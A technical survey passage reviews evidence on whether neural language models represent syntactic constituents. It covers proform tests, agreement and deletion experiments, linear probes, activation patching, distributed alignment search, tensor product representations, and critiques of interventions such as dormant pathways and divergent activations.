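*Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis* narrowed the method to proforms. The task was to pick the real constituent from two strings of equal length in the same sentence, so guessing would give 50%. With 18 proforms and a judge trained on linguists' judgements, taking each string's best result gave 77.0% accuracy, averaging gave 75.6% and a majority vote gave 70.8%. One would expect this order from one-way tests, since a noun phrase shouldn't score lower because *did so* can't replace it. Four proforms (*this way*, *did so*,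 *of it* and *it*) did better than the full set, with 80.0%.

The same study also changed the judge's training. A judge that sees inserted proforms only in damaged sentences may learn to treat any proform as a sign of damage. The study therefore used genuine sentences that already contained proforms, and marked where each proform was. Accuracy on new sentences rose from 84.0% with ordinary training to 85.6%.

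These results show that constituency tests can be automated and that they recover a good part of the trees linguists draw. They are weaker evidence that RoBERTa itself represents these word groups, because it only had to recognise bad sentences. The groups came from the tests and from the rule that they must form a tree.

### Agreement with a whole phrase

To learn whether a model itself uses a word group, researchers need behaviour that depends on the whole group. In *The star and the moon are bright*, the verb is plural because *and* joins two noun phrases, even though each noun is singular.

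An, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, tested this with five English and four French models. None was a transformer. Most were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. They measured how unexpected each verb form was by its surprisal:

*S*(word) = −log₂ *P*(word given the words before it)

The plural expectation is the surprisal of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. If *is* has a probability of 1/8 and *are* has 1/2, the surprisals are 3 and 1, and the plural expectation is 2. A positive number means the model gives the plural verb a higher probability than the singular.

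*The door and the window* is the crucial case because both nouns are singular, so a model can't get the plural from either one. Only one of the five English models, an LSTM trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, favoured *are*. Three of the four French models favoured the plural in the equivalent sentences, but they did much the same when *ou* ("or") joined the nouns. French allows a plural verb after *ou*, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes it harder to tell whether the models had learned what *and* does.

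When one or both nouns were plural, the models behaved as though they were adding up the nouns. They predicted a plural verb more strongly when more of the nouns were plural, and the noun nearer the verb had more influence. Which nouns are plural should make little or no difference when *and* joins them, since the whole phrase is always plural. The only model that had learned French gender agreement gave a similar result. A masculine noun joined to a feminine one requires a masculine adjective, but the model did not clearly favor either gender when the feminine noun came second.

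Simple counting doesn't explain everything. An and colleagues also put the joined nouns in longer sentences where they could not be the subject of the verb that followed, and all the models predicted a plural verb less strongly. In questions, where the verb comes before the nouns, none of the models captured the finer requirements that the verb places on the phrase. Two of the English models had been trained on hand-drawn trees, but this gave them no obvious advantage.

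These models are tiny and old, so the scores don't show what a current model can do. The design is still useful because its harder cases distinguish a model that represents the phrase as a unit from one that only adds up the nouns. In ordinary agreement sentences, adding up the nouns is enough to get *The doors and the windows are* right.

### Deleting words after one example

*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) tests which groups of words people and models delete when nobody mentions grammar. Each participant read that John has a special way of speaking and says *she had* instead of *She had an idea*, then guessed what John would say for *We put some orders together*. The answer *We put together* deletes the constituent *some orders*, while *We put some* deletes *orders together*, which isn't a constituent.

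This resembles the omission test, except that what remains in the example is usually a bad sentence. The bad sentence is deliberate, because a model trained on ordinary text has had little training in producing *she had* as a complete sentence.

In the first experiment, 30 people per language each completed 24 items in English or Chinese, and ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) completed 7,200 per language. Both people and ChatGPT deleted constituents more often than chance. ChatGPT did so in 61.8% of English items and 47.3% of Chinese ones, according to the *Peer Review File* for the published article. More examples improved its results, raising the English figure to 78.0%. On simpler sentences with the same structure in both languages, people deleted a constituent 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, while ChatGPT did so 87% and 43% of the time. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama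 3 gave broadly similar results in a version of the task with many kinds of constituent.

A second pattern is harder to explain as a general preference for neat chunks. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, and the new sentence has a verb followed by *for the future*. A participant could delete *the future*, which is also a noun phrase, or *for the future*, which has the same place in the tree as the deleted phrase. Both people and ChatGPT more often deleted *for the future* in English, but more often deleted only the noun phrase in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers switched preference when they did the task in English.

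Liu and colleagues also reconstructed whole trees from the deletions by testing each sentence repeatedly, each time after a different example. In their illustration, if 53% of responses to *John found the cat* delete *the cat*, 44% delete *found the cat* and 3% delete *John found*, then a tree that groups *found* with *the cat* accounts for 97% of the responses. A tree that groups *John* with *found* accounts for only 56%. Across 60 sentences per language for ChatGPT and 12 for people, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions. Choosing the best tree after seeing the data inflates this figure, but random deletions put through the same procedure scored significantly lower. The trees overlapped with the linguists' trees more than expected by chance.

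#### Trees or familiar chunks

The simplest objection is that constituents are often familiar strings. In Language Log's *Latent trees*, Mark Liberman shows that counts of adjacent words can indicate where a phrase divides. In a collection of medical abstracts, *sickle cell* occurs 10,561 times and *cell anemia* 2,422 times, which correctly suggests that *sickle cell anemia* divides after *cell*. *Rat bile* occurs 203 times and *bile duct* 22,366 times, so *rat bile duct* divides after *rat*. Any system that learns from word sequences has access to such patterns, and it would be strange if a large language model had not learned them.

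A reader's comment on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) argues that the deletion task requires picking out only one cohesive string at a time, which is different from representing a sentence as groups nested inside groups.

In one check in the supplement to the published version, *Active Use of Latent Tree-Structured Sentence Representation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT had to shorten meaningless sentences such as *The obvious summer lies on the retrieval*. It still deleted constituents more often than chance, even though word-pair counts can't have helped much with phrases like *obvious summer*. But it often refused to answer, and its constituent rate dropped sharply. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* took this drop as a sign that word meaning and syntax were not separable in this task.

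Another check directly supports the idea of familiar chunks. People and ChatGPT were more likely to delete only the noun phrase, keeping the verb and preposition together, when the two formed a common combination such as *look at*. The correlation between this tendency and the strength of the combination was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. Like *put off*, *look at* feels like a single unit but is not a constituent in the treebank.

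The experimenters also trained a GPT-2 network that had never learned from ordinary text but was given information about individual words and their positions. It needed about 100 examples with answers to match the rate ChatGPT reached after one example, and between 500 and 3,000 to match people. So knowledge of single words isn't enough to explain the result. Liberman's explanation is still possible, because it depends on how words occur together, and this network had no ordinary text from which to learn that.

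Ambiguous sentences fit least well with the claim that the deletions reveal a tree. In *The guy caught the rat with a scar*, the scar belongs to the rat, so *the rat with a scar* is a constituent. If the sentence ends *with a trap*, the trap goes with *caught*, so *the rat with a trap* is not a constituent on the sensible reading. If the deletions followed the structure that the meaning requires, ChatGPT would have deleted *the rat with a scar* more often than *the rat with a trap*, but it deleted *the rat with a trap* slightly more often. Native English speakers showed no clear difference either, so the task may not have forced a choice of reading.

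The published version makes a broader claim than the preprint. Its title replaced "constituency" with "tree-structured" after a reviewer pointed out that other theories of grammar might explain the deletions. Checking whether the deleted string was a constituent still separated real deletions from random ones better than any other single test, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where two measures based on dependency links did about as well.

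One comparison suggests that the deletion task captures something other than textbook knowledge of syntax. When the experimenters asked ChatGPT to draw the trees outright, those trees predicted people's deletions less well than the trees reconstructed from ChatGPT's own deletions. ChatGPT may have read about syntax in its training data, but the trees it drew weren't the best guide to how it or people grouped the words. The experiments provide good evidence that the model's behaviour follows many phrase boundaries, and weaker evidence that it builds a complete tree for each sentence.

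### Reading trees from activations

Researchers can use a probe to look for a sentence's tree directly in a model's activations. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa and three similar transformers. In one task, the probe received the activations of two words and predicted the type of the smallest phrase that contained both, such as a noun phrase or a verb phrase. The probe was linear, so it could only multiply each number in the activations by a fixed weight and add up the results. It was right 84.4% of the time for RoBERTa, 26.5 percentage points better than for a transformer with random weights.

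To rebuild a whole tree, the experimenters trained three linear probes on pairs of neighbouring words. One predicted the label of the smallest phrase containing the pair, another predicted how much deeper or shallower in the tree that phrase was than the one for the previous pair, and the third identified phrases made of a single word. Together these predictions determine the tree. The F1 score was 82.6 for RoBERTa and 51.4 for the random network, so the probes could reach more than half of RoBERTa's score without the model having learned anything. RoBERTa's score also isn't comparable with the 62.8 of Cao and colleagues, because these probes were trained on about 38,000 hand-drawn trees and also had to label the phrases.

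The probes may have relied on meaning, since words that belong together tend to make sense together. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts. (The abstract describes this as exchanging constituents, but the procedure exchanges single words.) One sentence about a Dutch publishing group became *Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group*. With two thirds of the words replaced in both training and testing, accuracy at naming the smallest phrase fell from 84.4% to 73.7%, but the lead over the random network hardly changed. The loss of meaning, or the grammatical damage done by some replacements, explains the drop, but the probes still recovered much of the syntax.

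The results for neurons matter more for the search for units. In the simpler task of labeling whether each word began, continued or ended a phrase, probes using 20–30% of the neurons matched the accuracy of probes using all of them, and the choice of neurons made little difference. A distributed representation would produce this result. It also means that a successful probe on one group of neurons doesn't single out that group, because another group would have done nearly as well.

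The probe used the activations of two words to identify which phrase they shared, but it did not find a vector for any phrase. The model might store the information as one item for the phrase, or it might spread the information over the words, with only the probe combining it.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models relied on the trees that probes find, one might expect those with more readable trees to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe looks for a matrix *B* that turns distance between activations into distance in a dependency tree:

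number of links between words *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations of the two words. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. To test the model's behaviour, the experimenters used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

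Probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Two other syntactic probes did no better. Among the 13 areas of grammar in the benchmark, only agreement between words like *herself* and the nouns they refer to showed a significant link with probe scores. Even that link is doubtful, because a control probe trained only on word meanings predicted scores on another part of the benchmark unrelated to its training.

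A real relationship would be hard to detect in this comparison because the 32 models' overall BLiMP scores were within about ten percentage points of one another. But Agarwal and colleagues also compared the two measures sentence by sentence on four difficult sets. They checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two results matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated measures that each succeed half the time would match about 50% of the time.

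The probes tested for dependency trees, so the finding may not fully apply to constituents. When Arps and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on the same treebank, only 54% of the groups in the constituency trees also appeared in the dependency trees. A probe for the groups found only in the constituency trees might predict behaviour better, but the data give no particular reason to expect this.

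The models did well on most of BLiMP, so a poor match doesn't show that they ignore syntax. They may use a form of the information that these probes don't detect, or use the same form in a way that the probe's score doesn't reflect. Even a good match wouldn't have shown whether the models store a phrase as a unit. Suppose a model correctly writes *are* after *The man and the woman*, and a probe correctly labels the phrase. The model might have stored "plural subject" as a single direction in one activation, or it might have collected *man*, *and* and *woman* separately when it reached the verb and worked out the plural there. The output and the probe's label would be the same in both cases. Replacing the suspected direction with the one from a singular phrase should change *are* to *is* only if the model relies on that direction.

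## Substitution tests on activations

Overwriting the "plural subject" direction with its value from a singular sentence is an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The input the model is processing is the base, and the input that provides the replacement value is the source.

### Predicting the result

The prediction comes from a causal model, which is a proposed set of variables and rules that would produce the right answers. For the base sentence *Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to*, the right answer is *Mary*. In one proposed causal model, the language model first determines whether the recipient was named first or second, then copies the name in that position. Let *V* be this position, which is "first" in the base sentence. In the source sentence *Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to*, the answer is still *Mary*, but *V* is "second".

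If *C* is the part of the activation that supposedly stores *V*, the test compares two outputs:

predicted output = causal model run on the base, with *V* set to its value in the source

actual output = language model run on the base, with *C* set to its value in the source

Setting *V* to "second" makes the causal model copy the second name in the base, so the language model should answer *John*. *John* is the wrong answer to both sentences, so an edit that copied the source's answer would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs for which the two models' outputs match.

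### Learning which direction to replace

Replacing a whole activation is simple, but replacing one direction within it takes a small calculation. If *v* is a direction of length 1, then *v* · *h* measures how far an activation *h* extends along it, and the edit is:

new activation = base + (*v* · source − *v* · base) *v*

Suppose the base is (1, 2), the source is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The component along *v* is 2.2 for the base and 2.6 for the source, so the edit adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (1.24, 2.32). Both coordinates change, but the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at −0.4. For a subspace with several directions, the formula is base + *PP*ᵀ(source − base), where the columns of *P* are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

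There are infinitely many directions to choose from. In 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to search them called distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the direction to make the predicted answers more probable, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. The experimenter then measures accuracy on new pairs.

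Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for *V* in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A single direction in the residual stream reached about 70% accuracy at the last token, just after layer 8. They found almost nothing at earlier tokens, even when they searched 16 of them together. They then tried the attention heads of layer 8 one by one, and each scored 0%. The two most important heads together stayed below 20%, and only a direction that ran across nearly all the heads did well. Someone who had tested only individual heads would have concluded that layer 8 has no unit for the position of the name. As with the linguistic tests, the failure of one candidate is little evidence about the others.

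### Binding words to positions

DAS looks for one variable at a time, but a sentence has many words, each in its own position. Tensor product representations describe how an activation could store all of them at once:

activation ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Each *f* is the vector for a filler, such as *cats*, and each *r* is the vector for its role, such as "subject". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. *W* is a grid of weights that combines the products into a vector of the right length, and *b* is a fixed vector.

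This small example leaves out the verb, *W* and *b*. Let *cats* be (3, 1), *dogs* (1, 2), "subject" (1, 1) and "object" (1, −1).

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| *cats* as subject | [3, 3, 1, 1] |
| *dogs* as object | [1, −1, 2, −2] |
| *cats chase dogs* (the sum) | [4, 2, 3, −1] |
| *dogs* as subject | [1, 1, 2, 2] |
| *cats* as object | [3, −3, 1, −1] |
| *dogs chase cats* (the sum) | [4, −2, 3, 1] |

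The two sentences now have different vectors, whereas plain addition would give them the same one. Every number in a sentence's vector mixes both words, but we can still recover each word. In *cats chase dogs*, averaging the numbers within each pair gives (3, 1), the vector for *cats*. Taking half the difference within each pair gives (1, 2), the vector for *dogs*. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* shows that a linear probe would perform this operation, known as unbinding, if activations had this form.

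The same arithmetic allows a precise substitution. To replace *cats* with *horses*, whose vector is (2, 5), subtract [3, 3, 1, 1] and add [2, 2, 5, 5]. The result is [3, 1, 7, 3]. All four numbers have changed, but half the difference within each pair is still (1, 2), so the vector for *dogs* is unchanged. This kind of edit, called constituent surgery, uses a replacement calculated from the formula, whereas ordinary patching copies one from a second run of the model.

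### Fitting the formula to a model

Nobody knows the filler and role vectors of a real model in advance. McCoy and colleagues estimate them in three steps:

1. They choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every word in the input a role.
2. They train the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the model's activations, as measured by mean squared error.
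3. They put the formula's output in place of the activations and check whether the model still does its task.

Unlike DAS, which learns from the effect of the swap itself, the second step does not favor vectors that change the model's answer. This difference matters for false positives, discussed later.

They applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Some role schemes assumed that each token's activation encodes only that token. Others assumed that it also encodes every earlier token, and these either based roles on word order or task structure or gave every word the same role. The best scheme on all six tasks used earlier tokens and task structure, with roles such as "adjective modifying the object". When the formula replaced the activations, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its usual level.

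In small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, a scheme with 21 roles that counted positions from both ends of the list fitted better than one with 729 roles that identified each letter by its two neighbours. This is evidence against the worry that a formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything.

### Moving *polite*

One of the tasks was to put a past-tense sentence into the present. Given *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, McCoy and colleagues made this edit:

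new activation = old activation − (*polite* as object adjective) + (*polite* as subject adjective)

If the edit works, the model should behave as if its input were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. Editing a single activation isn't enough because, under the role scheme, later tokens also encode earlier words. Changing *spy* to *astronaut* in *The spy helped the poet*, for example, means editing the activations at *spy*, *helped*, *the*, *poet* and the full stop, in every layer. The vectors differ from token to token because each role specifies both the position of *spy* and the token whose activation stores it.

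The experimenters tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem (−2 + **3** × −4 becomes −2 + **8** × −4) | 0.978 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| Change which function a line of code calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 0.950 |
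| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have done noticeably worse. Even so, each success required a specific change in the output. After the arithmetic edit, the model should answer −34 instead of −14, which random damage would be very unlikely to produce. Moving a relative clause also required a verb inside it to change from singular to plural.

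McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits on only the target word's own activations. Changing a word still worked almost as well, but changing a position worked much less well. The identity of a word therefore seems fairly local, while its position in the sentence is spread over the later tokens. An experimenter who had made only the local edit might have concluded that position wasn't a separable part of the representation.

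#### Position in the sentence or in the string

Perhaps the edit only moves *polite* a certain number of words to the left. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same move in word order but different moves in structure:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

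In both cases, *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth. If the edits only affected word order, the vector made for one sentence would work on the other. For these prepositional phrases, it almost never did. Matched edits succeeded at least 94% of the time, and mismatched edits about 0%. The separation was weaker with relative clauses, where mismatched edits succeeded up to 61% of the time, against 98–100% for matched edits. The model's representation clearly includes sentence structure, but for relative clauses the structure seems to be partly mixed with word order.

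### Whether the moved phrase is one unit

The fillers in these experiments are single words. To move *near the clever gardener*, the experimenters subtract and add a separate pair for each of the four words. This edit treats the phrase as a list of words, whereas a linguist who replaces *the customers* with *them* treats the phrase as one item. The edit's success is therefore good evidence that a word in a role is a unit, but much weaker evidence that the phrase is one.

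The accuracies also don't show whether a phrase moves as a unit or word by word. If each word moved independently with the 0.98 success rate found for adjectives, a four-word phrase would move correctly about 92% of the time. The actual accuracies for prepositional phrases and relative clauses fall on either side of that figure.

But the roles contain information about phrases. A model can't respond correctly to "adjective modifying the object" unless it tracks which noun the adjective modifies. It could do this without a vector for *the polite tourists* as a whole. A more direct test would fit one filler vector to the whole phrase and move it with a single subtraction and addition. The formula allows fillers with internal structure, but McCoy and colleagues used only single words and left this extension to future work.

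They have good evidence that fillers and roles are separate components. They fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as *doctor* as subject, and then used it to predict the missing ones. If the model stored "doctor-as-subject" as a single item, data on doctors as objects and other people as subjects wouldn't help with the prediction. With *n* missing combinations in a sentence, placing the leftover words at random would be right 1/*n*! of the time, which is 0.5 for two. On the examples used to tune the fit, five of the six GPT-OSS tasks scored between 0.94 and 1.00 with two missing combinations. Arithmetic scored 0.43, so there is no sign of separate components in that task.

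#### What the full stop encodes

The full stop is the first token at which a model has processed the whole sentence, so it seems a natural place to look for a complete syntax tree. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder (a second network) to reconstruct sentences from the activations at full stops in seven language models. They then replaced those activations with the formula's output. The decoder reconstructed sentences much better when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the sentence than when they were based on syntax.

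One possible reason was that the decoder had to produce words in order. The experimenters therefore trained new decoders to write out a constituency tree or a dependency tree, but the word-order roles still did better. They conclude that these activations mainly record sequence, and that a decoder can derive the tree from the sequence. This is compatible with the GPT-OSS results, which came from many tokens and from tasks that require grammar, but it means that evidence for structure at one token doesn't establish structure at another.

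#### Who chooses the roles

In all of these experiments, people chose the roles, so the method tests a hypothesis that can fail. For example, left-to-right positions are a sensible way to encode a list, but they fit poorly when the network had learned to reverse lists. Even a good fit doesn't identify the exact roles. Roles that count from both ends can fit as well as roles that count only from the left, because the fitting procedure can ignore the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they aimed to show that some formula of this kind fits.

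Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. If editing a part changes the answer, the answer depends on that part, but several accounts of what the part does may predict the same change. The two edits to *popular* are useful because an account based on word order and one based on sentence structure predict different results for them.

### Dormant pathways

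Like general substitution, DAS checks the result but not how it came about. It adjusts a direction until the model gives the predicted answer, and the model may reach that answer through a computation it does not normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged:

hidden numbers = (*x*, 0, *x*)

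output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first also copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Replacing the direction that combines the first and second numbers equally changes the base from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, even though the third number hasn't changed. The two inputs differ in the first number, and the edit transfers half of that difference to the second, which never varies when the network runs normally. By the usual standard, this direction passes the substitution test perfectly.

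MLPs are a likely place for this to happen in real models. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions can change without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for information about the name's position, although earlier work had found that this MLP played no significant part in the task. They measured how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappears on average.

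| Part replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

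The direction in the MLP depends heavily on a part that can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream barely depends on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine success.

#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing that the third number in the tiny network would fail the same check even though everyone considers it the right answer. Part of that number's direction is also disconnected, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, the edit moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

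They also argue that changing 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything. A fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and three parts with an effect this size could together change it.

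Wu and colleagues are right about the tiny network, and Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that its distinction between good and bad directions is artificial. The good and bad directions swap places if we describe the same hidden activations along different axes. Wu and colleagues are also right about a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to force one answer. But one comparison in the table doesn't depend on dividing a direction into connected and disconnected parts. Replacing the entire MLP activation did nothing useful, while replacing one direction inside it had a sizeable effect.

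### Parts that do more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from the network. If copying a learned part has a larger effect, the extra effect needs an explanation.

Their explanation is geometric. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose that switching inputs changes an activation by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of its two numbers. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Copying only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises the first number by 0.854 and the second by 0.354, for a total of 1.207. The input never changed the second number, so the network wouldn't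 produce the extra effect by itself. The tiny network's problem recurs if the output depends only on the second number, because copying the whole activation then has no effect, but copying the best direction still raises the output by 0.5.

DAS normally trains a direction to have a larger effect, so it tends to find directions that have more effect than the whole activation. Just before the output, copying the whole activation has the same effect as switching the input. Across 14 models, the usual version of DAS typically produced 1.64 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When the experimenters trained it to match the network's own effect instead, the result was typically within about 3% of that effect. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations inside six small models, ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. For the verb *cherished* in a film review,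 copying the whole activation at layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the input, while the learned direction produced 86%.

Some learned directions can still be useful. Even the successful direction in the GPT-2 residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and it may combine a real variable with an additional influence on the output. But a larger effect isn't better evidence, and a direction that has an effect where the whole activation has none is poor evidence that the network uses that location. Constituent surgery is less prone to this problem because it fits its vectors to the activations without optimizing them for their effect on the answer.

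### Maps that fit anything

DAS converts an activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them and converts it back. The conversion is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old numbers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the conversion can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough conversion can sort the activations however the algorithm requires.

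Their experiments confirm that this is a practical problem. On the task with Mary and John, flexible conversions reached 100% accuracy in untrained language models with random parameters. They also succeeded in models too small to solve the task. In both cases, the conversion was performing the computation that the experimenters meant to attribute to the model.

This is the closest parallel to general substitution, and the remedy for both is to limit what can count as a replacement. The pronoun test does this for words, and linear conversions do it for activations. But linear conversions assume that the model stores information linearly, which may not be true of all information. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

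They did find that simpler conversions became sufficient as the models trained. This suggests reporting the simplest conversion that passes and comparing it with the result for a random network. For constituent surgery, the formula is very restrictive once researchers have chosen the roles. But choosing the roles could bring back flexibility, especially if researchers tried many schemes and reported only the best.

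### Activations that no sentence produces

A linguistic substitution produces another string of words, which speakers can judge like any other, but an edited activation may be unlike anything the model would compute from real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural activations of one kind lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, moved real models' activations measurably away from their natural range.

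Whether it matters that an edited activation is unnatural depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call the difference harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, because it then can't affect the answer. They call it pernicious if the edit activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected answer, or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't measure. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty during training for edited activations that differ from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention.

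Constituent surgery allows a more direct check, because the intended result is usually an ordinary input. An experimenter can run the model on that input and compare the edited activation with the real one. In a test of this kind, *A Unifying Perspective* applies the formula's edit to one activation and ranks the activations of many real inputs by similarity to the result. The right input came first at least about as often as it did when the experimenters used differences between real activations. This result makes it less likely that the edits are wildly unnatural, although the nearest real activation could still be some distance from the edited one.

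In the full-stop experiments, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from real activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% from the formula's versions of those activations. McCoy and colleagues think the model has a slightly noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, since the decoder had trained only on real activations. But the difference also means that the formula's vectors aren't fully interchangeable with the model's own, and an edit built from them may work better than the model's own processing would.

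The underlying obstacle, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Researchers can count a test's false positives directly only in networks whose structure is known.

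## Coordination and omission tests on activations

Coordination joins two phrases of the same type, such as *the customers and the neighbours*, into a larger phrase that fits wherever either of them would. An activation contains nothing like the word *and*, so researchers have to decide what it means to join two candidates. Three procedures come close:

- Joint edit: edit two candidates at once and check that both effects appear.
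- Shared slot: put the sum or average of two candidates where one would normally go, and check whether the model acts on both.
- Interaction: measure whether two parts matter only together, which would suggest that they belong to one larger unit.

Researchers have run versions of all three procedures, but on different kinds of candidate units, including attention heads, single neurons, vectors for personality traits and input words. The interaction measure has a simple formula that also helps interpret the other two.

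### The interaction formula

Let A and B be two parts of a model, and let *v* be the model's performance when only the named parts are intact. For example, *v*(A) is the performance with A in place and B removed. The interaction is:

*I*(A, B) = *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

| Case | *v*(AB) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(neither) | *I*(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
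| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each part makes its own contribution | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, A adds 0.6 whether B is present (1.0 − 0.4) or missing (0.7 − 0.1). A researcher can therefore predict the effect of removing A without knowing anything about B, which is evidence that A and B are separate units. If the interaction is not zero, the effect of each part depends on whether the other is present, and the two need to be described together.

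A negative interaction doesn't show that A and B belong to different units. For instance, the six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after *an* seem to act as backups for one another within a single group.

Zero interaction is informative only if the parts matter, since two irrelevant parts also give zero. The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a score is 1 with neither part, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If the researcher takes logarithms to base 2, the scores become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0. The model is the same in both cases, so a researcher who claims that two parts are separate has to state the scale.

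Testing parts in pairs can also miss interactions in larger groups. If any one of three parts is enough for the task, removing two of them doesn't hurt performance, so every pair has zero interaction while the third part is in place. Only removing all three shows that the group matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines interactions for groups of every size, but the number of groups doubles with each added part.

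### Interactions between words

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, applied this idea to pairs of input tokens in GPT-2 and in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For tokens A and B, they measured:

interaction = ‖*p*(both) − *p*(A) − *p*(B) + *p*(neither)‖ / ‖*p*(both)‖

Here *p* is the model's list of output probabilities with only the named tokens of the pair present, averaged over samples of the other tokens. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is never negative, so this version can't distinguish words that the model needs together from words that can replace each other.

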